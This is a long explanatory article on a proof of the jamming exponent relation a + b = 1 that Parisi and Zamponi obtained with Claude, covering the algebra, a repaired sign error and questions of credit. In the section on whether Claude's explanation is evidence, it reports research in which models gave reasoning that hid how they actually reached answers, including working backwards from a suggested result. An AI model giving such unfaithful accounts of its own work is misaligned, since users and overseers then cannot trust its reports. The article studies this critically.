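The 2017 argument is short and relies on matching different regimes, as the CKPUZ theory does throughout. But it also uses the behaviour of the pressure on the crowded side of the transition, so it does not explain why the equations for J and p₁, together with D = 2N, are enough to imply the relation. The paper states that "in principle it must be possible" to get a more direct proof from the properties of those equations, but it does not give one.

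The 2026 preprint does not cite this earlier argument. Live Science reports that Parisi and Zamponi were surprised to find the solution in the equations themselves, without outside physical assumptions. The 2017 paper had suggested that such a proof should exist, and multiplying the equation for p₁ by f(1 − f) provided that proof.

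## How the test function can be found, and why the physicists had missed it

When Parisi asked Claude how it had found the proof, Claude answered that it had worked backwards from the conclusion it wanted, without any sudden inspiration. One can check whether such a route exists by starting from the condition D = 2N and looking for test functions that lead to it. Parisi and Zamponi's preprint introduces f(1 − f) without explaining how anyone might arrive at it, so the calculation below is a reconstruction.

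### A search that starts from D and N

The integrals D and N contain p₁, f and f′, but no J and no separate factor of t. This suggests a test function that depends on t only through f, of the form ξ = φ(f) with φ still unknown. Because p₁ decays so slowly on the right and grows on the left, the integrals converge only if φ is zero at f = 0 and f = 1.

A shorthand saves much of the algebra. For any function g(t), let

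Lg = (c/2) g″ + (b − cs) t g′ − (c²/2) J′g′.

The equation for f then becomes

Lf = −c f(1 − f),

and the equation for p₁, after multiplication by ξ and integration by parts, becomes

∫ p₁ [Lξ + (b − a) ξ] dt = 0.

The same L appears in both, which is why functions of f are good candidates. By the chain rule, the first derivative of φ(f) is φ′f′ and the second is φ′f″ + φ″(f′)², where the primes on φ mean derivatives with respect to f. Hence

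Lφ(f) = φ′ Lf + (c/2) φ″ (f′)².

All the terms with J′ and t are inside Lf, and the equation for f replaces Lf with −c f(1 − f). These terms therefore drop out for every φ, and what remains is

(b − a) ∫ p₁φ dt − c ∫ p₁φ′ f(1 − f) dt + (c/2) ∫ p₁φ″ (f′)² dt = 0.

The last integral resembles D, but it has an extra weight φ″. It is a multiple of D for every p₁ and f only if φ″ is constant. Then φ is quadratic in f, and because it is zero at f = 0 and f = 1, it must be a multiple of f(1 − f). Requiring the integral to be a multiple of D therefore determines the test function up to a constant factor, which makes no difference.

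With φ = f(1 − f), φ′ is 1 − 2f and φ″ is −2. The second integral becomes K − 2N, the third becomes −2D, and the sum is the identity in the proof:

(b − a − c)K + 2cN − cD = 0.

N appears in exactly the proportion to D needed for the condition D = 2N, even though the search did not require N to appear.

Another natural guess would be f²(1 − f), since N contains this function. It is also zero at both ends, and the terms with J′ and t cancel just as well. But the result is

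(b − a)N + c(D − 2N) + 3c ∫ p₁f³(1 − f) dt − 3c ∫ p₁f(f′)² dt = 0.

Marginal stability removes the second term but leaves two new integrals, and the theory gives no information about them. The equation is true, but it does not determine a + b.

So one can find f(1 − f) by working backwards from D = 2N. The only real decision is to try functions of f, and after that the search takes a few lines. Without that decision, one has to choose among functions of t, J, J′ and f in any combination, and most of these leave terms that do not cancel.

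### Whether Claude's explanation is evidence

The reconstruction makes Claude's account believable, but it also shows that the account is weak evidence of how Claude found the test function. The finished proof was already in the conversation when Parisi asked about it. Anyone with a proof, including a language model, can work out a sensible route to it afterwards, whatever computation produced the test function.

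Researchers at Anthropic have compared a model's explanation of its method with its internal computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, contributed to its answers. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. That method is correct, and the model had probably learned the description from texts that explain addition, but the description did not match the computation the researchers found.

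The same study includes a case of working backwards. The researchers asked for 5 × cos(23423), rounded down to a whole number, and added that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model could not compute the cosine of so large a number. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied by 5 and confirmed the 4. The trace showed that the 0.8 came from the suggested answer: the model had divided 4 by 5 and then presented the steps in the forward direction. (The cosine is in fact about 0.755, so the correct answer is 3.)

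This case shows that a model can carry out a backward search internally, at least a very simple one, so Claude's account of its work on the jamming proof describes something that such systems do. But the model's written steps concealed the search, so the way a model presents its reasoning is a poor guide to the order in which the reasoning happened. The tracing method is also limited. It replaces parts of the model with simpler approximations, and the researchers reported that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

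Chen, Benton and colleagues tested more cases, using only the models' outputs, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once plain and once with a hint towards a particular answer. If a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, it had evidently used the hint, and the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned this. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The models wrote this reasoning before they answered, when they had no finished solution to rationalise, so an explanation that a model gives afterwards, at a user's request, deserves no more trust.

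Both studies used older models on much easier tasks, so their percentages may not hold for Claude Opus 4.7. Also, much of the work in a proof, unlike in a sum, has to be done in writing. A draft showing Claude trying f²(1 − f), getting two extra integrals and moving on to f(1 − f) would be better evidence of a backward search than any later description of one.

Bucci suggests a different way a model might reach such an idea. He lists test functions, changes of variable and intermediate lemmas among the things a language model learns to produce from the mathematical texts in its training. When a new problem resembles familiar ones, the model can then produce a plausible step that nobody had tried in that setting. On this view, f(1 − f) may have come first, as a familiar kind of expression, and the algebra that justified it afterwards.

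The finished proof would look the same either way. An experiment might distinguish the two possibilities. One could give the same model the equations for J and p₁ many times, sometimes with the condition D = 2N and sometimes without it, and count how often it proposes f(1 − f). If the model works backwards from the condition, it should propose this function much less often when the condition is missing. Parisi and Zamponi report no such experiment, and Claude's account remains plausible but without independent support.

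### What the physicists were looking for

Parisi and Zamponi find it "difficult to say" why they had not seen the proof, but they offer a reason. They believed that the functions p₁ and J had a deep and direct relationship, and they kept looking for it instead of trying an approach like Claude's.

Zamponi told Physics World that he and his colleagues had spent years looking for something complicated, such as a symmetry hidden deep in the theory. Wyart's work had encouraged this, because it reached the same relation from a completely different theory. Live Science reports that this agreement suggested to Zamponi and his colleagues that they needed "entirely new physical concepts" to link the two. When two theories agree and no one knows why, it is reasonable to look for a principle behind both rather than a calculation such as an integration by parts.

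They were partly right about p₁ and J. The two functions are related because L appears in the equation for f, which comes from J, and the equation for p₁ contains the same L with its derivatives moved across by integration by parts. But this relationship between the equations does not give a formula for p₁ in terms of J, and comparing graphs of the two functions does not reveal it.

The search for new concepts cannot fully explain why the physicists missed the test function. In their 2017 paper on the perceptron, the group that included Parisi and Zamponi had already written that a direct proof from the equations should be possible, so they had some reason to expect an answer of the kind that Claude found. But they still did not know which test function to use, or that they should use one at all.

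The preprint adds a more technical reason, that the simple approach was "hard to see due to the many algebraic cancellations". Without the shorthand L, little in the first lines of the calculation suggests that so many terms will cancel. A person trying a test function by hand might reasonably give up after a page of terms in J′ and t. A language model can write out that page quickly, so a failed attempt wastes little time.

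### How close the 2014 calculation came

Charbonneau and colleagues had come across the same cancellations in 2014, when they derived the condition D = 2N. The connection is easiest to see in the full theory, before it is restricted to the matching region.

Let Q(y, h) be the distribution of gaps h at level y of the hierarchy, with the weight that the theory attaches to each gap. Let F(y, h) be the version of f that covers all gaps and turns into f(t) in the matching region. The theory also contains a function γ(y), which encodes the mean squared displacements at the different levels and falls as y^(−c) when y is large. In this notation, marginal stability means that

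∫ QF² dh

has the same value at every level y.

Parisi and Zamponi give the equations that determine how Q and F change with y. If one combines them for an arbitrary function φ(F), the drift terms cancel as they did above, and the result is

d/dy ∫ Qφ dh = (1/γ)(dγ/dy) ∫ Qφ′F(1 − F) dh − (1/2y)(dγ/dy) ∫ Qφ″(∂F/∂h)² dh.

With φ = F², the left side is zero because of marginal stability. The right side then gives a relation between two integrals, which becomes D = 2N close to jamming. Charbonneau and colleagues obtained their condition this way, by differentiating the integral of QF² with respect to y.

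The choice φ = F is even simpler. Its second derivative is zero, so the last integral disappears:

d/dy ∫ QF dh = (1/γ)(dγ/dy) ∫ QF(1 − F) dh.

Since the integral of QF² does not change with y, one may subtract it on the left without affecting the derivative. Writing M(y) for the integral of QF(1 − F), this gives

dM/dy = (1/γ)(dγ/dy) M.

M and γ therefore change at the same relative rate, which means that M is a constant multiple of γ. Near jamming only the matching region contributes to M, because elsewhere F is almost exactly 0 or 1. That region has a height of order y^a and a width of order y^(−b), so M varies as y^(a−b), while γ varies as y^(−c). The two can stay proportional only if

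a − b = −c,

and with b = (1 + c)/2 this is a + b = 1.

This version is also a reconstruction, not one that Parisi and Zamponi give. It relies on the same equations and assumptions as their proof, and both need F to stay between 0 and 1 so that M is not zero. But this version has so little algebra that the result is easy to see. If the physicists had also differentiated the integral of QF in 2014, they would have found the relation between a and b.

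The physicists had a reason to differentiate the integral of QF², since marginal stability keeps it constant. The integral of QF is not constant and has no comparable role in the theory, so they had no similar reason to differentiate it. The shortcut is also unavailable when one works only with the equations for J and p₁. In the matching region, the integral of p₁f is infinite, because f approaches 1 on the left while p₁ grows. One has to subtract f² from f before integrating, which gives f(1 − f), the function in Claude's proof.

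### Earlier uses of the method

Zamponi told Live Science that a pure mathematician who works full time on such equations might have spotted the solution. He thinks Claude gave the two physicists access to mathematical training just outside their usual field. The history of the method supports this view.

The method of multiplying a linear differential equation by a chosen function and moving the derivatives onto that function goes back to Joseph-Louis Lagrange in the 1760s. The chosen function then has to satisfy what mathematicians call the adjoint equation, a standard topic in university courses. Mathematicians also multiply non-linear equations by a chosen function, which often comes from the solution itself.

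The equation for f belongs to a family in which this is common practice. The Fisher–KPP equation describes, for example, how an advantageous gene spreads through a population, and it has solutions in the form of a front that moves at a constant speed v. Seen by an observer who travels with the front, the height u(x) satisfies

u″ + vu′ + u(1 − u) = 0,

with u equal to 1 far behind the front and 0 far ahead of it. No simple formula for u exists at most speeds. But one can multiply the equation by u′ and integrate over all x. The first term contributes nothing, because u″u′ is half the derivative of (u′)², and u′ is zero at both ends. The last term becomes the integral of u(1 − u) from u = 1 to u = 0, which is −1/6. Therefore

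v ∫ (u′)² dx = 1/6.

This is an exact relation between the speed of the front and its steepness, and the integral has the same form as D without the weight p₁.

Benguria and Depassier took the idea further in *Speed of Fronts of the Reaction-Diffusion Equation* (1996), which allows growth terms other than u(1 − u). They rewrote the equation to give the front's steepness as a function of its height u, multiplied it by a freely chosen positive, decreasing function of u, and integrated. Every choice gives a lower bound on the speed. Some bounds are weak, but suitable choices bring the bound as close as one likes to the speed of the slowest possible front. As in the jamming proof, the multiplier is a function of the front's height and has to be chosen well.

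A specialist in such problems would have recognised f as a front, since it goes from 1 to 0 and its equation contains the growth term f(1 − f). That growth term is the test function, and it would have been an obvious candidate, though it is hard to say how soon the specialist would have tried it. Probability theorists could have approached the problem differently, because the rule for Lφ(f), with its extra term in φ″, has the same form as Itô's formula. They have used that formula since the middle of the twentieth century to calculate how a function of a randomly moving quantity changes on average.

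In the front problems, mathematicians multiply the equation of the front itself, whereas the jamming proof multiplies the equation for p₁ by a function built from the equation for J. F² already has the same role in the 2014 derivation of D = 2N. Both mathematicians and the physicists themselves had therefore used the method before, and the new element was the choice of f(1 − f) as the multiplier.

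## The error Zamponi found and how it was repaired

At jamming, the identity from the test function reduces to (1 − a − b)K = 0, which gives a + b = 1 only if K is nonzero. K is positive if f stays between 0 and 1, and an early version of Claude's proof argued for each bound separately. The argument for f ≤ 1 was correct, but the one for f ≥ 0 contained a sign error.

### Why the range of f matters

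K is the integral of p₁f(1 − f). The product f(1 − f) is positive when f is between 0 and 1 and negative when f is outside that range. For example, it is 0.25 at f = 0.5 and −0.11 at both f = −0.1 and f = 1.1. If f left the range somewhere, that part of the integral would be negative and might cancel the rest.

The other factor, p₁, comes from a probability, so it cannot be negative. Parisi and Zamponi also show that it is never zero. If p₁ were zero at some point, its slope there would also be zero, since otherwise p₁ would be negative on one side. Because p₁ obeys a linear second-order equation, its value and slope at one point determine it everywhere. If both were zero at one point, p₁ would be zero for all t, which it is not.

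The proof still has to establish the range of f. The computed f lies between 0 and 1, so a + b = 1 is already as certain as the numerical work. But a proof that relied on a computed graph here would not be fully analytical, and Parisi and Zamponi write that for a fully analytical one "we have to work more".

### The argument that f cannot exceed 1

The equation for f is

(c/2) f″ = −c f(1 − f) + (c²/2) J′f′ − (b − cs) t f′.

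Suppose f is above 1 somewhere. It tends to 1 on the far left and to 0 on the far right, so it must have a highest point at some finite t. The slope f′ is zero there, both terms with f′ disappear, and the equation becomes

f″ = −2f(1 − f).

If the highest value of f were 1.1, f″ there would be −2 × 1.1 × (−0.1) = 0.22. But f″ can't be positive at a peak, because a positive second derivative means the curve bends upwards. The same contradiction arises for any highest value above 1, so f never exceeds 1.

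This is a simple case of the maximum principle, which bounds the solution of a differential equation by examining it where it would be largest or smallest. The argument doesn't require a formula for J, but f must have a second derivative everywhere, and it does because the jumps at t = 0 cancel.

### The same argument for f ≥ 0

Claude used a mirror image of this argument for the lower bound. If f is below 0 somewhere, it has a lowest point, where f′ is again zero and f″ = −2f(1 − f). If the lowest value were −0.1, f″ would be −2 × (−0.1) × 1.1 = 0.22.

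Zamponi caught the error. The argument needed f″ to be negative at the minimum to produce a contradiction. But a curve should bend upwards at a minimum, so a positive f″ is expected and there is no contradiction.

Both examples give 0.22 because f(1 − f) is symmetric about f = 1/2. At any turning point where f is below 0 or above 1, the curve bends upwards. This rules out peaks above 1 but not dips below 0.

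The equation for a travelling front, u″ + vu′ + u(1 − u) = 0, has solutions with such dips. If x is time and u is the position of a ball, the equation describes the ball rolling from a hilltop at u = 1 and coming to rest at the bottom of a valley at u = 0, with vu′ as friction. If v is at least 2, the friction stops the ball from overshooting the bottom. If v is 1, the ball swings back and forth across the bottom, and each swing is eventually about a sixth as large as the one before. This solution goes from 1 to 0 and never exceeds 1, but it is negative in places, so the turning-point argument alone cannot show that a front stays positive.

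### Going back to the equations in y

Parisi's diagnosis was that the equation has a family of solutions, and that f is negative somewhere in most of them. In the preprint, Parisi and Zamponi describe a discrete family of solutions to the equation for J, labeled J₀, J₁, J₂ and so on by how many times the corresponding f changes sign. Only J₀ has an f that stays between 0 and 1. If so, no argument from that equation alone could prove f ≥ 0, because the other solutions would satisfy it too. A proof would need something else to select J₀, the physical branch.

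Parisi proposed returning to the earlier CKPUZ equations, from which the equation for J comes. These describe how the theory changes with y, the level in the hierarchy of groups, and they have definite starting values. If f starts within the bounds and cannot leave them as y changes, the bounds hold at every level.

The starting point is a function j(y, h), which turns into −(c/2y)J(t) in the matching region. Let subscripts h denote derivatives with respect to the gap h, and let γ̇ be dγ/dy, where γ(y) encodes the mean squared displacements. The step s is now a function of h, equal to 1 for negative h and 0 for positive h. The equation for j is

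∂j/∂y = (γ̇/2y) [ −s/γ + j_hh − 2y(hs/γ) j_h + y(j_h)² ].

The two-variable version of f is

F(y, h) = s − γ j_hh.

(The numbered definition of F in the preprint has a misprint in the last term. The formula above agrees with the one in its introduction.)

To find how F changes with y, one differentiates this definition:

∂F/∂y = −γ̇ j_hh − γ (∂j/∂y)_hh.

The last term requires two derivatives of the equation for j with respect to h. On either side of h = 0 the step is constant, so the bracket in that equation becomes

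j_hhhh − (2ys/γ)(2j_hh + h j_hhh) + 2y[(j_hh)² + j_h j_hhh].

The definition of F now removes the higher derivatives of j, since j_hh = (s − F)/γ, j_hhh = −F_h/γ and j_hhhh = −F_hh/γ. The terms that contain no derivative of F add up to

(γ̇/γ) [ −(s − F) + 2s(s − F) − (s − F)² ] = (γ̇/γ)(s − F)(s + F − 1).

Multiplied out, the product (s − F)(s + F − 1) is F(1 − F) + s² − s, and s² − s is zero as before. The complete equation is

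∂F/∂y = (γ̇/2y) F_hh + γ̇ (j_h − hs/γ) F_h + (γ̇/γ) F(1 − F).

In the matching region, where F depends on y and h only through t, every term is proportional to 1/y. Cancelling that factor gives back the equation for f.

### The Fisher–KPP equation and its starting values

The direction in y matters. Since γ falls as y grows, γ̇ is negative, and so is the factor in front of F_hh. An equation with a negative factor there describes diffusion in reverse, which sharpens differences. One therefore has to start with the smallest groups, at the largest value of y, and work back towards y = 1. Let Y be this largest value, which goes to infinity at jamming, and let τ = Y − y. Then

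∂F/∂τ = (|γ̇|/2y) F_hh + |γ̇| (j_h − hs/γ) F_h + (|γ̇|/γ) F(1 − F).

This is a Fisher–KPP equation with an extra drift term. It is named after Ronald Fisher and after Andrei Kolmogorov, Ivan Petrovsky and Nikolai Piskunov, who published on such equations in two papers in 1937. In the example of the advantageous gene, F is the fraction of the population that carries it. The first term on the right describes how the carriers spread out, the second how they drift, and the third how their share grows. Growth is slow when almost nobody has the gene and stops when everybody has it.

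At τ = 0 the function j is zero, so F equals the step s, which is 1 for overlapping pairs and 0 for the others. As τ increases, diffusion blurs the step, and F takes values in between. The equation keeps F between 0 and 1 whenever its starting values are in that range, just as a fraction of a population cannot fall below 0 or exceed 1.

Parisi and Zamponi check this by looking at the first moment when F would touch one of the limits. Suppose it touches 1 at some h. That point is a maximum in h, so F_h is zero and F_hh is zero or negative. The growth term vanishes because 1 − F is zero, so ∂F/∂τ is zero or negative and F does not rise through 1. If F touches 0 instead, the point is a minimum, so F_h is zero and F_hh is zero or positive. The growth term vanishes because F is zero, so ∂F/∂τ is zero or positive and F does not fall through 0.

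They present this argument only as a sketch and refer to textbooks for the rest. The sketch has two weak points. The inequalities allow ∂F/∂τ to be exactly zero, which does not quite exclude a crossing, and F has the values 0 and 1 from the start, so there is no first time at which it reaches them. The standard remedy is to allow a small margin and then shrink it.

For the lower bound, let r be the largest value of |γ̇|/γ, and let the margin be δ = εe^(2rτ), with ε very small. At the start, F + δ is positive everywhere. Suppose it first reaches zero at some later τ. Where it does, F = −δ, F_h = 0 and F_hh ≥ 0, so diffusion cannot lower F. The growth term can lower F, but at a rate of at most rδ(1 + δ). Meanwhile δ increases at the rate 2rδ, which is larger as long as δ is below 1. F + δ is therefore increasing when it is supposed to reach zero from above, which is impossible. So F stays above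 −δ, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, F cannot be negative.

The growth term helps with the upper bound because it is negative when F exceeds 1, which pushes F back toward 1. It is also negative when F is below 0, but there it pushes F further from 0. The mirror argument failed because of this asymmetry. If F were slightly negative at the start, the equation could make it much more negative. The lower bound holds because none of the starting values are negative.

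The bounds 0 ≤ F ≤ 1 hold for every y and h. If the scaling limit exists, F becomes f in the matching region, so f also lies between 0 and 1.

### A shorter route to f ≥ 0

The repair works, but the stated reason for it is wrong. For a given c, the equation for J has at most one solution that goes from 1 on the far left to 0 on the far right, not a family of them.

The comparison used to correct the slopes in the shooting method also proves that there is only one f. The difference w between two such solutions is zero at both ends, so if it were positive anywhere, it would have a peak. But (c/2)w″ = w there, so the curve would bend upwards, which is impossible at a peak. Exchanging the two solutions shows that w cannot be negative either, so they are the same.

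One can also prove f ≥ 0 from the equation for J, without going back to the equations in y. The proof below is not in the preprint. It begins with J itself. At any turning point of J,

J″ = (2/c)(J − s).

J stays between 0 and 1, because a peak above 1 would have a positive J″ and a dip below 0 a negative one, which is impossible. On the right, where s is 0, J″ is positive at any turning point, so J can't have a peak there. That rules out dips too, because after a dip J would need a peak to come back down to 0. On the left, where s is 1, J can't have a dip, and the same reasoning in the other direction rules out peaks. J therefore has no turning points and falls from 1 to 0, so J′ is negative.

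As before, the equation for J implies

f = (cs − b) t J′ + J + (c²/4)(J′)².

For t ≥ 0 the first term is −btJ′. None of the three terms is negative, and J is positive, so f is positive.

For t < 0 the first term is −(b − c)|t||J′|, which is negative, and one has to show that J outweighs it. The upper bound f ≤ 1 helps here. On the left (c/2)J″ is f − 1, so J″ cannot be positive, and J falls more and more steeply as it approaches t = 0. Between t and 0 it therefore drops by at least |t| times its steepness at t:

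J(t) ≥ J(0) + |t||J′(t)|.

Putting this into the formula for f gives

f ≥ J(0) + (1 − b + c)|t||J′|.

Both terms on the right are non-negative, because b − c is less than 1, and J(0) is positive. So f is positive on the left as well.

Parisi's diagnosis is correct when applied to the equation for f instead. That equation alone, with J′ treated as a known function, has many solutions with the right limits. Far to the right, they can decay as slowly as t^(−c/b), or about t^(−0.59), and this tail can be positive or negative. The turning-point argument could not have excluded the solutions with negative tails. But none of the extra solutions equals s + (c/2)J″ for the J in the equation, and the turning-point argument does not use that relation.

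The shorter proof assumes that J exists and gives the bounds on f directly for any such J, so this step of the proof no longer depends on F having a scaling limit.

With either proof, f(1 − f) is never negative. Since f is continuous and goes from 1 to 0, it also takes every value in between, so f(1 − f) is positive over some interval. Because p₁ is positive everywhere, K is greater than 0, and a + b = 1 follows. (In their proof that K is positive, Parisi and Zamponi call the passage of f from 1 to 0 monotone without showing it. The proof does not need this, but it is true: while f is between 0 and 1, the equation for f allows peaks but no dips, and a curve that leaves 1 and later has a peak must have had a dip first.)

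### Who made the repair

Zamponi found the error in the lower bound, and Parisi diagnosed it and came up with the plan to use the equations in y. In the preprint, they do not credit either of themselves individually, writing only that they pointed out "some inconsistencies in an early version" and that the model corrected these "by itself".

Those words could be accurate for an algebra mistake, since a model can redo the calculation once the wrong line is identified, but they fit the lower bound less well. Claude may have derived the equation for F and checked the bounds without help, but someone first had to decide to stop using the equation for f and work with F. If Parisi made that decision, Claude corrected the error by itself only in the sense that it carried out his plan.

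Other accounts divide the credit differently. Bucci, describing the same preprint, writes that the authors corrected the inconsistencies and does not mention that the model did so. Physics World calls the errors minor but reports that the proof needed several rounds of refinement and verification. A headline from the education site Orizzonte Scuola, which Zazoom reproduces, has Parisi saying that the AI had the idea but he steered it. The repair of the lower bound fits that description, since the proof already had the test function and needed a new direction at one point.

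It is unclear from these accounts who first wrote down the Fisher–KPP equation. The best evidence is the order of the messages in the deposited conversations. If the equation first appears in Claude's reply to Parisi's proposal, Claude turned a general plan into a specific argument, which is a larger contribution than fixing a sign. If Parisi named the equation himself, Claude mostly did the calculations.

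The error had little effect on the result because it did not affect the identity. But the faulty argument concerned a step the proof needs, and the mistake was easy to overlook because the argument for the upper bound looks almost the same and is correct. The later checking was also incomplete, since a claim about a family of solutions for J remained in the preprint although a few lines of similar reasoning disprove it.

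## Checking, editing and publication, and what the proof assumes

After Zamponi first read the proof on the plane, someone still had to check every line. According to a press statement that Lee quotes, the proof needed "several rounds of verification and revision by the authors". Among other things, they found the sign error in the lower bound.

### From Claude's draft to the journal

Once the argument was in place, Parisi and Zamponi asked Claude to write it up. They say that it did so "in mathematical language", and the paper is laid out like a mathematics article, with numbered lemmas, propositions and theorems. This makes the proof easier to check, because each lemma comes with its own conditions. For example, the lemma about test functions holds for any ξ that, along with its derivative, vanishes faster than an exponential at both ends. A reader can check the integration by parts without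 knowing which ξ the proof will use, and then check separately that f(1 − f) vanishes fast enough.

The physicists edited the draft for accuracy and readability and removed passages they considered unnecessary and "obscure". They do not list these passages, but comparing the paper with the conversations on Zenodo should show what they were. Removing an obscure passage is safe only if the proof is complete without it, so this editing was also part of the checking.

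Claude Sonnet 4.6 refined some minor steps. This is a weak check, since two models from the same company may well make the same mistakes. The editing also left some rough spots. For example, the preprint uses θ for both the step function and the exponent of the weak forces, at one point in the same paragraph.

The preprint carries the date 2 June 2026. The *Journal of Statistical Mechanics: Theory and Experiment*, which had published the CKPUZ theory in 2014, published the article on 1 July as number 073301. Neither the preprint nor the press coverage gives the dates of submission and acceptance. If the physicists submitted the paper when they posted it, then refereeing, revision and production together took 29 days, which is fast for a theoretical paper. (IOP Publishing, which publishes the journal, also publishes Physics World, so the magazine's article is not entirely an outside view.)

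As of early December 2026, no correction, revised preprint or independent check of the proof was known. Two papers from October cite the article. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) assesses how well AI agents solve problems in theoretical physics. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (2026) is about formalization, writing a proof in a language such as Lean so that a computer can check every step. These citations don't show that anyone has redone the algebra, and there is no sign that anyone has formalized this proof.

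The identity should be fairly easy to formalize, since it needs only calculus. Bucci writes that the strongest constraint on a mathematical statement is to translate it into a formal language and have a machine verify it. Both the mirror-image argument for f ≥ 0 and the claim that the equation for J has a whole family of solutions would have failed this test. But the computer would start from the equations for J and p₁, so it could not detect an error in the physics behind them.

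Zamponi has since turned to another problem, in which spheres land one at a time at random positions and stay fixed. The process ends when no more spheres fit. He told Live Science that AI greatly speeds up the coding on this problem, but that he has had to provide "the vast majority of the conceptual ideas".

### The theorem with its conditions

The result, with all its conditions, is as follows. Let c lie between 0 and 1, and let b = (1 + c)/2. Let J solve its equation with the limits 1 and 0, and let p₁ be a positive solution of the linear equation, with eigenvalue a and the right power laws at both ends. If D = 2N, then a + b = 1.

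This is a statement about two differential equations and a condition on integrals, so someone could accept it even if they doubted the whole theory of jamming.

The preprint does not prove that the functions J and p₁ exist, and its theorem would be vacuous if they did not. Standard methods can fill this gap, but the argument that follows is not in the preprint.

For J, the constants 0 and 1 serve as barriers. The left side of its equation is 0 at both constants, while the right side is −s, which is never positive, at J = 0 and 1 − s, which is never negative, at J = 1. A textbook theorem then guarantees, on any finite interval around t = 0, a solution that stays between 0 and 1 and goes from 1 at the left end to 0 at the right end. Widening the interval step by step gives a solution for all t, and one can check that it still tends to 1 as t → −∞ and to 0 as t → +∞.

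Dividing p₁ by a suitable positive function turns its linear equation into the Schrödinger equation for a quantum particle in a bowl-shaped potential whose sides rise as t². The particle can have only certain energies, and only its lowest-energy state has a wavefunction that never changes sign. The energy here is b − a, so for each c there is exactly one a with a positive p₁. The relation a + b = 1 then means that the lowest energy equals c, and at jamming b − a is indeed 0.70787 − 0.29213 = 0.41574. The solution with one sign change, which the physicists had examined in their unpublished check, has the second-lowest energy.

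There is also a value of c for which D = 2N. As c goes from 0 to 1, a + b changes continuously from 1/2 to 2, so it equals 1 somewhere, and the identity then gives D = 2N. This argument doesn't rule out a second such value, but the numerical work has found only one.

### What the proof takes from the 2014 theory

The connection with spheres depends on results that Parisi and Zamponi take from the CKPUZ theory: the existence of its full solution, the scaling form near jamming, the relation b = (1 + c)/2, and the marginal-stability identities.

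The full solution centres on γ(y), which encodes the mean squared displacements. Given γ, two equations determine how the distribution of gaps changes from level to level. An integral over that distribution, which one can call W(y), must then give back the same γ:

1/γ(y) = y W(y) − ∫₁^y W(z) dz.

Parisi and Zamponi assume that some γ satisfies this loop and that only one does. They consider both well established numerically.

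The scaling form is the assumption that γ falls as y^(−c) at large y and that the distribution near h = 0 becomes y^a p₁(t). Substituting these forms into the full equations gives the equations for J and p₁, which shows that the power laws are consistent with the theory, but not that the theory's actual solution follows them.

The equation u′ = −u² shows how the two can differ. One of its solutions is the power law u = 1/x. If u is 1 at x = 0, the solution is 1/(x + 1), which is within 1% of the power law at x = 100. If u is −1 at x = 0, the solution is 1/(x − 1), which diverges to minus infinity at x = 1 and never comes near the power law.

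For jamming, the numerical solutions follow the scaling form. Parisi and Zamponi would still like a derivation from the full equations that shows the corrections vanish as y grows.

The same gap affects their argument that f stays between 0 and 1, since the bounds on F(y, h) carry over to f only if F settles into a fixed shape near h = 0. They write that they "have not undertaken" a proof of this, and they list the existence of the physical branch among their open points. The equation for J is enough to show that this branch exists and that f stays between 0 and 1 on it, but whether the full theory leads to it remains open. In principle, F could keep changing shape slowly as y grows, and then the theory would have no exponents a, b and c.

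The relation b = (1 + c)/2 comes from counting powers of y. In the matching region, the term j_hh in the equation for j grows as y^(2b−1), and the term s/γ grows as y^c. Both terms remain in the limit only if 2b − 1 = c, so the relation holds if the scaling form does.

Marginal stability is not a separate assumption either. Differentiating the condition for γ gives

dW/dy = −γ̇/(yγ²),

because the two terms without a derivative of W cancel. One can also calculate dW/dy from the equations for the distribution of gaps. The result is the same expression multiplied by ∫ QF² dh, where Q is the weighted distribution, including a factor for the density. The two agree only if

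∫ QF² dh = 1

at every level where γ changes with y. This is the condition that the replicon is zero, and differentiating it once more leads to D = 2N. A solution with groups inside groups without end is thus marginally stable automatically.

The proof depends on two unproved assumptions: that the 2014 equations have a solution, and that this solution takes the scaling form near jamming.

### From mechanical stability back to the theory

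Parisi and Zamponi leave open whether the reverse is also possible, at least in infinitely many dimensions: deriving the hierarchy of groups from packings on the verge of giving way.

Wyart's relations alone cannot be enough for this, because they connect α, θ and κ but leave one of the three free, whereas the CKPUZ theory determines all of them. The experiment by Wang, Shang and colleagues shows that a packing can satisfy the mechanical relation with quite different exponents, although the sheared disks they used had friction and so fall outside the theory.

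A derivation would have to use more than how a single packing responds when a contact opens. The hierarchy describes where many different arrangements lie relative to one another, while Wyart's argument covers only one arrangement and its immediate neighbours.

### Physical theory and mathematical rigour

Zamponi told Physics World that the infinite-dimensional theory is "mathematically rigorous", whereas Wyart's relies on some assumptions. He and Parisi are more cautious in the preprint, where they write that a "fully rigorous construction in the mathematical sense" is beyond the scope of their paper.

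Such a construction would start from the definition of the system, hard spheres in d dimensions. It would then have to prove that the spheres' properties approach the solution of the CKPUZ equations as d grows, and only then derive the exponents. The 2014 theory gets its equations from the replica method. Physicists trust this method because it has worked so often, but it contains a step that nobody can justify in general.

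The step is easiest to see in a disordered magnet. Physicists need the average of the logarithm of a random quantity Z. They calculate the average of Zⁿ for whole numbers n, treat the result as a formula valid for every n, and take its slope at n = 0. But the values at whole numbers do not determine that slope. For example, sin(πn) is zero at every whole n, so adding it to the formula changes none of those values, but it raises the slope at n = 0 by π. In the theory of hard spheres, the number of copies also has to take non-whole values, and it goes to zero at jamming.

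Mathematicians have overcome this difficulty for the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model, which David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed in 1975. It describes a simplified magnet in which each spin points up or down and every pair of spins has a random coupling that favours either the same direction or opposite directions. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick treated all replicas as equivalent and found a negative entropy at low temperatures. That is impossible here, because the entropy is an average of the logarithm of a number of states, which is always at least one.

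Parisi removed the contradiction around 1980 by letting the replicas form groups within groups, and obtained a formula for the model's free energy. Leticia Cugliandolo, a physicist at Sorbonne University, says in Physics Today's *Parisi shares Nobel Prize for breakthroughs in understanding disordered systems* that Parisi "found a different paradigm for what ordered phases can be".

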